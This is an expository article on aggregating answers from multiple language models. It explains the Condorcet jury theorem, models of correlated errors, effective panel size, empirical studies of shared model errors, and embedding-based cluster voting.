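# Combining the answers of several language models when their errors are correlated

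## Why several answers are combined, and what the argument assumes

A large language model is a program that responds to a prompt by generating text piece by piece, using patterns learned from very large collections of text. Most systems choose each piece partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Each run that produces an answer is called an instance. A system can run several instances, from one model or from different models, and combine their answers into one output using a procedure called an aggregation rule. As with juries and second medical opinions, the hope is that when one instance makes a mistake, the others will outvote it. This works only if the others do not make the same mistake, and the usual argument for combining answers depends on the assumption that they mostly don't.

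### What systems combine, and where

Choices from a list, such as true or false, approve or reject, or options A to D, are the easiest answers to combine. The system counts votes. Voting is a selection rule because it always returns one of the answers it received. With numerical scores, such as a mark from 1 to 5 for an essay, the system can also take an average, which can be a number that no instance gave. Free text is harder to combine because two correct answers rarely use the same wording, so a program must either group answers by meaning before it counts them or turn them into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings should lie close together. A program can then measure the distances between the embeddings and look for their center.

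Sampling one model many times and taking a vote is called self-consistency. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 worked solutions per problem, ignored the reasoning and kept the most frequent final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced a single GPT-4 grader with a panel of three smaller models from three developers, taking votes on right-or-wrong judgements and averaging 1-to-5 scores. The panel agreed more closely with human graders and cost less than a seventh as much.

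Fixed panels of models now do fact checking and code review, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026). Teams of agents, which are model instances that can use tools and act on other systems, also use votes. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a case in which several model validators must approve a change to an account's permissions before it takes effect. If a majority wrongly approves the change, the account's permissions are altered, whereas in other uses a wrong majority may only give a user a bad answer.

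### The Condorcet jury theorem

The argument for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. He considered a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and p is above one half. The voters' successes are also independent: learning that one voter got the question right does not change the odds that another did. Under these conditions the majority of an odd number n of voters is right with probability

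P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n voters are right. P(n) rises with n and approaches 1. The reason is the law of large numbers: in a big enough group the share of correct votes settles near p, and p is above one half.

If five voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three are right (30.9%), exactly four are right (36.0%) and all five are right (16.8%). If the five always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter.

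Real systems fall in between. For example, *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses one model in three ways, with different examples and context, to classify speakers at city council meetings. The three versions are right on 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of cases, and their majority vote is right on 87.7%. If their errors had been independent, as the theorem assumes, the majority would have been right on about 94%. Voting therefore gained one point over the best version, instead of nearly eight.

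With more than two possible answers, a vote can be more accurate than the formula predicts, because wrong answers may scatter. If 40% of instances give the right answer and the other 60% are split evenly among a dozen wrong ones, the right answer still wins. Wang and colleagues based self-consistency on this premise, expecting faulty reasoning to reach the same final answer less often than sound reasoning does. The advantage disappears on questions where many instances tend to give the same wrong answer.

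### Why separate voters are not independent voters

Voters can be dependent even if they do not talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats assuming otherwise as a standard mistake. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lied convincingly, many of them will make the same mistake. For language models, He and Yu list the corresponding common causes: shared weights or lineage, overlapping training data, and the same prompt, retrieved documents, or tools.

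Repeated samples from one model are independent on any single question, but not across questions, because some questions are harder for that model than others. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time overall, with 90% accuracy on three quarters of the questions and 10% on the rest. A vote among five samples raises accuracy to 99% on the first group and lowers it to below 1% on the second. Overall accuracy is then 74.6%, and more samples cannot raise it above 75%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that, with many samples from one model, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

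Philosophers studying juries faced the same problem. They can restore independence by holding all the common causes fixed, such as the evidence and the witnesses, but the competence condition then fails in some circumstances. If the evidence is misleading, for example, the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. A weaker version of the theorem still holds. Larger groups do better, provided that circumstances favour the truth more often than they mislead, but even an enormous group goes wrong whenever the shared circumstances mislead most voters.

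### The common-cause model

The formula can include a common cause with one extra number, c. On each question, with probability c, all voters copy a single draw, which is right with probability p. Otherwise they vote independently. The copying represents anything that pushes every instance to the same answer, even if no instance sees another's output. Anchan and Sen (2026) use this model for parallel calls to a language model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*.

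The error rate is ε = 1 − p. Two voters are both wrong with probability cε + (1 − c)ε². Subtracting ε², the probability if their errors were independent, gives the covariance of their error indicators (1 for wrong, 0 for right), which is cε(1 − ε). Dividing by the variance of each indicator, ε(1 − ε), gives c. So c is also the error correlation ρ, the correlation between two instances' error indicators across questions.

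The majority is right with probability cp + (1 − c)P(n). As n grows, P(n) approaches 1 and the majority's accuracy approaches 1 − cε, where ε = 1 − p. Adding voters therefore cannot bring the error rate below cε. With p = 0.7 and c = 0.4, accuracy is about 78% with five voters and approaches 88% as more are added.

| Number of voters, each right 70% of the time | Independent errors (c = 0) | c = 0.4 | All errors shared (c = 1) |
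|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.2% | 70.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 82.1% | 70.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 88.0% | 70.0% |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of about 0.4 among nine model judges on one task, so assuming that value is not extreme.

Reliability engineers have long used a similar model, the beta-factor model, for redundant machinery. In this model, a fixed fraction of a component's failures come from a cause that disables all the copies at once. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies it to three language-model replicas and a majority voter. The paper also adds a minimum failure rate, because the program that counts the votes can fail too, and adding replicas doesn't prevent that.

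The 88% depends on both ρ = 0.4 and the assumption that voters copy all at once or not at all. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) studies dependence in both juries and machines. In its best-known model, each voter separately decides, with some probability, to copy an "opinion leader". Suppose the leader is also right 70% of the time and each voter copies with probability 0.63, which again gives ρ = 0.4. When the leader is wrong, only about 26% of a large group is right, so the majority is wrong too. As the number of voters grows without limit, the majority's accuracy therefore approaches 70%, the same as one voter's alone.

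The error can also fall much further than the common-cause model allows. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), a shared failure raises the error rate of each of the nine workers instead of forcing one answer on all of them, and the workers still err independently at the higher rate. If that rate stays below one half, the group's error approaches zero as more workers are added, despite the correlation. In Li and Hai's model, a common factor shifts every member's judgement a little or a lot, and any positive correlation leaves a minimum error above zero, however large the group.

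A measured ρ therefore gives only a range for the benefit of adding voters. Anchan and Sen calculate this range for instances that err independently given the difficulty of the question. For an error rate of 5.5% and ρ = 0.12, the common-cause floor is 0.7%, but other patterns of dependence with the same error rate and ρ could leave a vote among unlimited instances wrong up to 3.1% of the time.

Correlation also affects how far a unanimous answer can be trusted. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a user who sees only the verdicts cannot tell a panel that is unanimously right from one that is unanimously wrong. This hardly matters if errors are independent, because five voters who are each right 70% of the time are right 98.6% of the time when they all agree. In the common-cause model with c = 0.4,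 the figure is 76%. When the five disagree in that model, their majority is right 81% of the time, so a split panel deserves slightly more trust than a unanimous one. This reversal depends on the model's all-or-nothing copying, which means that any disagreement proves no copying took place. Milder forms of dependence need not produce it, but any dependence that makes all-wrong panels more common relative to all-right ones weakens unanimity as evidence.

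### Independent noise, corrupted minorities and shared errors

Aggregation rules come from several fields, each concerned with a different kind of failure. An example shows why this matters. Five judges rate a text whose correct score is 40 out of 100.

Suppose the correct answer is 40 and five judges answer 36, 38, 41, 42 and 44. This is independent noise, where each judge is off by a little, in no common direction. The average is 40.2 and the median (the middle value) is 41. More judges bring the average closer to 40. Plain voting and averaging suit this case, as does the classical practice of giving more weight to voters with better track records.

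If one judge malfunctions or an attacker controls it, so that the 42 becomes 100, the average jumps to 51.8 but the median stays at 41. Computer scientists call the worst version of this a Byzantine fault, in which a component may output anything, including a deliberately misleading answer. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals who must agree on a plan of attack by messenger while some among them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". The paper shows that with unsigned messages the loyal generals can cope with m traitors only if there are at least 3m + 1 generals in all. Much of that difficulty arises because a traitor can tell different generals different things. A single program that reads every answer itself avoids this problem, but it still needs the corrupted answers to be a minority. Two methods for that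 case are the geometric median, which returns the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the answers, and Krum, which picks the answer closest to its nearest neighbours. Researchers designed Krum for training one model on many machines, some of which might send in corrupted updates.

In the remaining case the judges answer 88, 89, 90, 91 and 42. Four judges share an error, perhaps because the text has a feature that all four overrate, though none has been attacked or has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The average is 80 and the median is 89, so the median, which protected against the corrupted judge, now does worse than the average. It treats 42, the only roughly correct score, as the outlier because it separates sound scores from unsound ones only by how close they are to most of the others.

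He and Yu trace the gap to how the guarantee is defined. Byzantine fault tolerance sets a limit on how many participants may misbehave and assumes that the rest judge correctly. A language-model validator can follow the protocol, answering on time, signing properly and telling everyone the same thing, and still approve a change that it should have rejected. He and Yu accept that counting each such validator as Byzantine is a cautious approach, but the guarantee holds only up to its limit, and an error that most instances share exceeds any limit below one half. They also distinguish scattered errors, which may leave the vote short of the required number so that no change takes effect, from coinciding errors, which give an invalid change enough approvals to take effect.

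## How much language models' errors overlap

The value of combining answers depends on how often models make the same mistakes. Several groups have measured this since 2024, on pools of up to a few hundred models. Their figures are hard to compare because some groups count the questions that two models both get wrong, some count identical wrong answers, and some estimate how many independent votes a panel of models is equivalent to.

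### Four measures of overlap

We can calculate the error correlation ρ from the common-cause model using counts of wrong answers. Suppose two models each miss 200 of the same 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, they would have about 40 misses in common. If they have 104 in common, the covariance of their error indicators is 0.104 − 0.04 = 0.064. Dividing by the variance of each indicator, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, gives ρ = 0.4. Statisticians also call this correlation the phi coefficient.

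ρ rises as much when two models choose different wrong options as when they choose the same one. The models' error rates also limit ρ. If one model misses 10% of questions and the other 5%, ρ cannot exceed 0.69, even if the second model errs only on questions that the first misses. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) therefore also reports ρ as a fraction of the largest value that the error rates allow.

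Some papers instead estimate a latent correlation. They assume that each model has a hidden, continuous tendency to fail on a question and errs when this tendency crosses a threshold, and they estimate how these tendencies correlate between models. The latent correlation can be much larger than ρ, so the two should not be compared directly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a mean ρ of 0.53 across 67 models on one set of mathematics problems, and a mean latent correlation of 0.78 from the same answers. Li and Hai report a latent correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families, and a median of 1.00 between repeated samples of one model.

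To test whether two models make the same mistakes, researchers can take the questions both get wrong and count how often their wrong answers match. This excludes questions that either model answers correctly, so two models do not look alike merely because both are accurate. With four options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. But the matching rate does not measure how often both models are wrong. If two models are both wrong on only ten of 1,000 questions and give the same wrong answer on nine of those, their matching rate is 90%. On true-or-false questions, the rate is always 100% because there is only one wrong answer.

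Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that corrects for accuracy and also distinguishes different mistakes. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. For questions with m options,

observed agreement = the average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option),

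expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1),

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies, whose wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models with 70% accuracy and four options, it is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they actually agree on 70% of questions, CAPA is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38.

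The effective number of votes, n_eff, turns a correlation into a panel size. The average of k independent error indicators, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/k. If every pair of indicators has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff gives

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

This is k when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. As k grows, n_eff rises towards 1/ρ, so judges with ρ = 0.4 are never worth more than 2.5 votes, however many there are. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. It matches panels by the variance of their average error, which is different from how often the majority is right. In the common-cause and opinion-leader models, for example, the same ρ can go with very different majority accuracies. The formula also doesn't account for how good the judges are, so nine poor judges and nine excellent ones with the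 same ρ have the same n_eff.

Questions that are hard for every model affect most of these measures. Two models with nothing else in common will tend to both fail on them, which raises ρ and so lowers n_eff. Shared difficulty also raises CAPA, because the expected agreement is calculated as if every question were equally hard. The matching rate need not rise, since it doesn't depend on how often both models are wrong. Researchers can reduce this effect by comparing models only within groups of similarly difficult questions, provided they have a separate way to judge difficulty.

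### Matching wrong answers across hundreds of models

In an early study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of over 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. Every pair of models gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and the median pair's agreement on wrong answers was 13 standard deviations above chance.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) extended this to more than 350 models. It used existing answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face (349 models on 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models on 14,042 questions). When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some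 pairs made almost identical errors. For example, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

The team then used regression to find which features go with a higher matching rate. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted rate was 5 points higher. On HELM, the same difference in accuracy added 13.5 points, while a shared developer added only 2.2. Two accurate models from different companies can therefore overlap more than two less accurate models from the same company.

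For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well the résumé suited the job description in 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 pairs themselves and subtracted their ratings from the models'. The remaining errors correlated at about 0.65 for typical models from different companies. This figure is a correlation between the sizes of rating errors, so it isn't the ρ defined for 0/1 errors. Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have suited the job badly, so the whole difference can't be attributed to error.

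Goel and colleagues also found that similarity, measured with CAPA, rose with accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. They found this pattern on both of the tests they used.

There are two reasons to be careful with this trend. First, Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and more accurate models may choose those more often. Second, answer keys contain mistakes. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error, and this distorts the figures most for strong models. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, both models are marked wrong on all of them, and their real mistakes are independent. If each model makes real mistakes on 30% of the other questions, the faulty key produces a ρ of only 0.07. If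 each makes real mistakes on 3% of them, ρ is 0.49, and the key is at fault in 97% of the cases where both are marked wrong.

Some of the errors that models appear to share are faults in the test. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option marked wrong, and in six of them the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited the answers marked wrong for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the raw error rates mixed real mistakes with grading errors and flawed questions. Faulty keys probably explain only part of the trend Goel and colleagues found, because they chose tests on which even the best models still made many mistakes.

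### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli measured how much errors overlap in a panel of nine language models, like the panels people use to grade text. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

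On MNLI, the main dataset, ρ averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs of judges. The formula gives n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. Adding more such judges could not raise n_eff above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, and a panel of five reached 1.96 on average. The formula assumes that every pair has the same correlation, which is only a rough approximation because individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method that doesn't need this assumption gave 2.16.

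| Dataset | ρ | n_eff | Best single judge | Panel majority | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |

The last column comes from a simulation. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then tabulated how often each judge gave each label for each correct label in each group. The simulation drew each judge's vote independently from these tables and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times per item. The simulated judges therefore had the same accuracy as the real ones, the same typical confusions and the same trouble with disputed items, but one judge's mistake no longer made another's more likely. The real panel scored 8 to 22 percentage points lower than the simulated one.

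All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. Equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right on more than 99.9% of such items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The 90.9% accuracy implies that on 29 of those 51 items they all chose the same one of the two wrong labels.

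Shared difficulty seems to explain little of this correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement, the average ρ dropped from 0.391 to 0.06. However, human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what is difficult for a model. An item that people find easy may mislead every model, and the shuffling method counts those shared errors as dependence between the judges. The majority answer is equally wrong either way, but the cause, and therefore the remedy, may differ.

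### How well the figure of two votes holds up

Many of Kohli's items have no clear answer. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the most disputed third, and on 22 no label had the support of half the annotators. Some of these "errors" are really minority opinions. On the 179 clearer items, though, n_eff rose only to 2.67. Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, where they pick the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance, and found a ρ of 0.44 and an n_eff of 1.99. The judges tended to favour the response labelled A, which may have added to the correlation.

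The number of votes a panel is worth also depends on what the panel is for. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 judges on the same three collections of items. When answers were scored as right or wrong against a single correct label, the 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges were. The panel's mix of labels was about as close to the full mix that people gave as a random draw of 2.3 to 3.75 human labels per item would be. A measure of how varied the judges' deviations were gave 4.2 to 6.5. The figure of about two votes therefore applies to right-or-wrong scoring, but the other two measures also gave figures far below 32.

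Kohli reports that human annotators have an n_eff of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the models, and takes this as a sign that the deficit is specific to language models. The comparison favours people because the correct answer is defined as the one that most annotators gave. A mistake that most people make therefore counts as correct, and only the models can be collectively wrong. The human figure also comes from ten labels drawn at random for each item from the pool of 100, rather than from ten particular people whose habits would carry over from one item to the next. The data suggest that models depart from human opinion together, but do not show that people share fewer errors than models about matters of fact.

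Although the panel did not beat its best judge on MNLI, voting gained 4.5 points over the average judge, which was right 67.5% of the time, and nobody can identify the best judge without a set of correct answers. In other settings, a panel can beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), which deals with labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. The panel outperformed every single judge, even though the judges had a ρ of 0.36 and were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. A low n_eff limits what further judges can add, but the first few can still help.

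Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and later models show similar overlap. Chen tested 15 models available in June 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that a program could mark. The average ρ was 0.464 on a mixture of four standard tests and 0.382 on the harder MMLU-Pro.

The correlation was much higher for financial forecasts. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models predicted share prices, and their errors were correlated at ρ = 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters with the same individual accuracy. Models that make the same prediction about a share are right or wrong together, because they are judged against the same price movement.

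| Panel | Number of judges | ρ | n_eff | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Chen, mixed tests | 15 | 0.464 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 15 | 0.382 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| *Unanimously Bullish*, share prices | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Some papers put correlations between judges' scores into the same formula. *RoPoLL* (2026), for example, reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges. These are not error correlations, because two perfect judges would also give highly correlated scores.

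### Why models make the same mistakes

Common lineage is the easiest cause to check, since researchers usually know which company made a model. *SynthAVE* found a ρ of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Gorbett and colleagues found 0.36 and 0.26 on 15 open-weight models, and the differences on Chen's two sets of questions were only 0.07 and 0.02. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each paired models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After adjusting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai could not establish that family affected how often models wrongly approved the same bad cases. Sharing a family seems to add some overlap, but most of the overlap also occurs between families. Whether mixing families improves a vote also depends on how accurate the added models are.

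Shared training data could explain why errors overlap between different companies' models. Developers may use much the same public text, or text that other companies' models wrote. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses per prompt from each. The average similarity between different models' responses, measured using embeddings, was 71% to 82%. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest both explanations but tested neither. Their prompts have no correct answer, so the study measures how similar the responses are, not whether the models make the same errors.

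Models' answers may be less alike than they look. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to one prompt share a topic and a style, which raises their similarity. They reanalysed responses from the original study and found that even answers with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some effect remains after this correction, because the original pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But neither study has a human comparison group. People have called time a river since antiquity, so models may repeat the image because it is common in human writing, not because they learned it from each other.

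The evidence on training methods is thinner. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy in models with extra training to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make models more diverse. Kohli found that changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of sampling barely affected ρ, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. The judges also shared a bias towards "contradiction". It was the correct label for 16.5% of MNLI items, but mistaken verdicts of contradiction accounted for about half of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong. Difficulty alone would not push every judge towards the same label, though Kohli could not determine whether the bias came from the data or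 from later training.

Numerical estimates help to separate difficulty from a shared belief because they show the direction of each error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of quantities. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average for the item. Between models, the average errors correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. The models tended to overestimate the same items and underestimate the same items. Difficulty alone would make the errors large on the same items, but not necessarily in the same direction. Models from one family were not noticeably more alike than others. A check of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly wrong, and removing them made little difference.

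Other results do not show why errors overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. On 92 health-related items that the decision model had judged wrongly, three language models matched its verdict 55.8% of the time, against 27.5% expected by chance. Difficult cases, faulty human labels or shared training data could explain this. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to train models that differ in only one respect and compare their errors. Commercial models differ in many respects, and their developers do not publish most of the details.

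## Voting on clusters of similar answers

Before counting votes on free text, a system must group the answers that mean the same thing. If three instances answer "$5M", "$5,000,000" and "5 million", a system that compares characters counts three different answers with one vote each. Similarly, two correct programs can differ in almost every line. Self-consistency avoids the problem by counting only short final answers, but a summary, code or a paragraph of advice has no short final answer to count.

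### From embeddings to a vote

The program first uses an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector. It then measures how similar two vectors u and v are by the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|).

This cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Next, the program groups the answers, usually by agglomerative clustering. Each answer starts in its own cluster, and the program repeatedly joins the two most similar clusters. Under a common rule called average linkage, the similarity of two clusters is the average similarity over all pairs of answers with one from each cluster. When the joining stops, the program returns one answer from the largest cluster, so the procedure is a selection rule, like an ordinary vote.

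Suppose five instances are asked why a pump stopped. A, B and C answer that a filter was blocked, each in different words, while D and E answer that the motor overheated. The similarities are 0.92 for A and B, 0.88 for A and C, 0.86 for B and C, 0.90 for D and E, and 0.60 for every other pair. The program joins A with B, then D with E. C's average similarity to A and B is 0.87. If the program keeps joining clusters down to a similarity of 0.85, C joins A and B, and the blocked filter wins by three votes to two. If it stops at 0.90, C stays alone and the vote is tied.

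### Fixed thresholds and data-driven clusters

The alternative to a fixed threshold is to let the answers determine the number of clusters, often with a measure called the silhouette. Take the distance between two answers to be one minus their similarity. For each answer, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

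(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 when the answer sits well inside its cluster. An answer alone in its cluster scores 0. The program tries different numbers of clusters and keeps the grouping with the highest average. In the pump example, the three-to-two grouping averages 0.73, compared with 0.45 if C stays alone, so the program groups C with A and B without needing a threshold.

A similarity threshold that suits one embedding model may not suit another. In the simpler procedure used in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026), the first answer starts a cluster, every remaining answer with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it joins, and the next unassigned answer starts another cluster. When Azizi kept the threshold at 0.7 but changed the embedding model, one alternative gave similar results, another merged too many answers, and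 a third, e5-large-v2, gave degenerate clusters. Measurements in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) may explain this. E5 models gave similarities between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs of sentences that people had rated as very dissimilar, whereas most other models gave such pairs 0.2 to 0.8.

The silhouette is less sensitive to this difference in scale because it compares distances with one another. However, it is undefined for a single cluster, so a program that relies on it alone must divide the answers into at least two groups, even if they all agree.

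### Embedding-Based Agreement

In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) tested a vote of this kind, which they call Embedding-Based Agreement. It groups the answers by average linkage, chooses the number of clusters by silhouette, and returns the member of the largest cluster nearest to its centre (the average of the cluster's vectors). The three tasks were writing Python functions that must pass a set of tests, solving mathematics problems, and summarising 1,000 news articles. The main experiments used two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model generated 512 answers per question, and the team repeatedly drew sets of up to 256 from these.

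Ontalvilla and colleagues report gains of up to 4 points on code and 17 on mathematics over a randomly chosen answer. Summaries improved by at most about one point on a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. In their detailed results, the largest mathematics gain was 12.4 points when the program embedded whole solutions and 16.4 when it embedded only the final answers. Ordinary voting on the final answers gained 19.1 points.

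| Accuracy on mathematics problems | Llama 3.1-8B, 256 answers | Qwen3-8B, 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer | 52.8% | 84.5% |
| Largest cluster, whole solutions | 63.9% | 89.7% |
| Largest cluster, final answers only | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| Exact vote on final answers | 71.9% | 91.2% |
| Solution nearest the centre of all solutions | 63.9% | 85.9% |
| Solution farthest from that centre | 30.0% | 76.2% |

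Embedding whole solutions does worse than embedding final answers, probably because the vectors also reflect the wording and order of the reasoning. So if a program can extract a short answer, it should count exact matches instead. Clustering is meant for code and summaries, from which a program can't extract a short answer.

The last two rows leave out clustering. With Llama, the solution nearest the centre of all solutions was right as often as the one from the largest cluster, and Ontalvilla and colleagues conclude that clustering adds little. That conclusion doesn't fit their Qwen results, where clustering gained 5.2 points over a random solution and the solution nearest the overall centre gained only 1.5.

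Instead of taking the answer nearest a cluster's centre, a system can ask a language model to choose. Ontalvilla and colleagues compared their clustering method with one that shows the model all its own answers and asks which is most consistent with the others. With four candidates, the model's choice was better for Llama on code (69.3% against 67.9%) and for Qwen on mathematics (88.3% against 86.7%), but worse for Qwen on code. The model's choices on code got worse as the number of candidates grew. Llama's accuracy fell from 70.0% with eight candidates to 67.5% with 128, while its accuracy with clustering rose to 70.1%. On the mathematics problems, the candidates soon filled the model's context, the amount of text it can read at once. Neither method is clearly better for a handful of answers, but clustering works better for large numbers.

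Each experiment used answers from a single model. The gains show that a model's answers tend to concentrate around its better ones, but they give no information about errors that different models share. Llama's accuracy on mathematics stopped rising at about 64 answers, as expected if the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer.

### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, apply cluster voting to business tasks and make a much stronger claim. Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard that allows at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system divides a task, such as checking an invoice against a contract, into small steps and runs each step five times, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. It puts answers in the same cluster if their cosine similarity is at least 0.85. If the largest cluster holds at least 60% of the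 answers, a language model picks the most correct and complete answer in that cluster. Otherwise the system adds four runs at a time, up to 13 in total.

Letting a model pick the answer could help if a cluster contains both good and bad answers. But only one instance picks, so no others can outvote its mistakes. Patel and colleagues do not test this step separately, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

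Patel and colleagues report that a single run is wrong on 5% of steps, or 50,000 per million. Five runs reduce this to 1,100 per million, and 13 runs reduce it to 3.4. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 3.4 per million, the system would have to complete about 880,000 steps without an error. Patel and colleagues give neither the number of steps they tested nor the number of errors they found. In their appendix, they derive the rates from the formula for a majority of independent voters.

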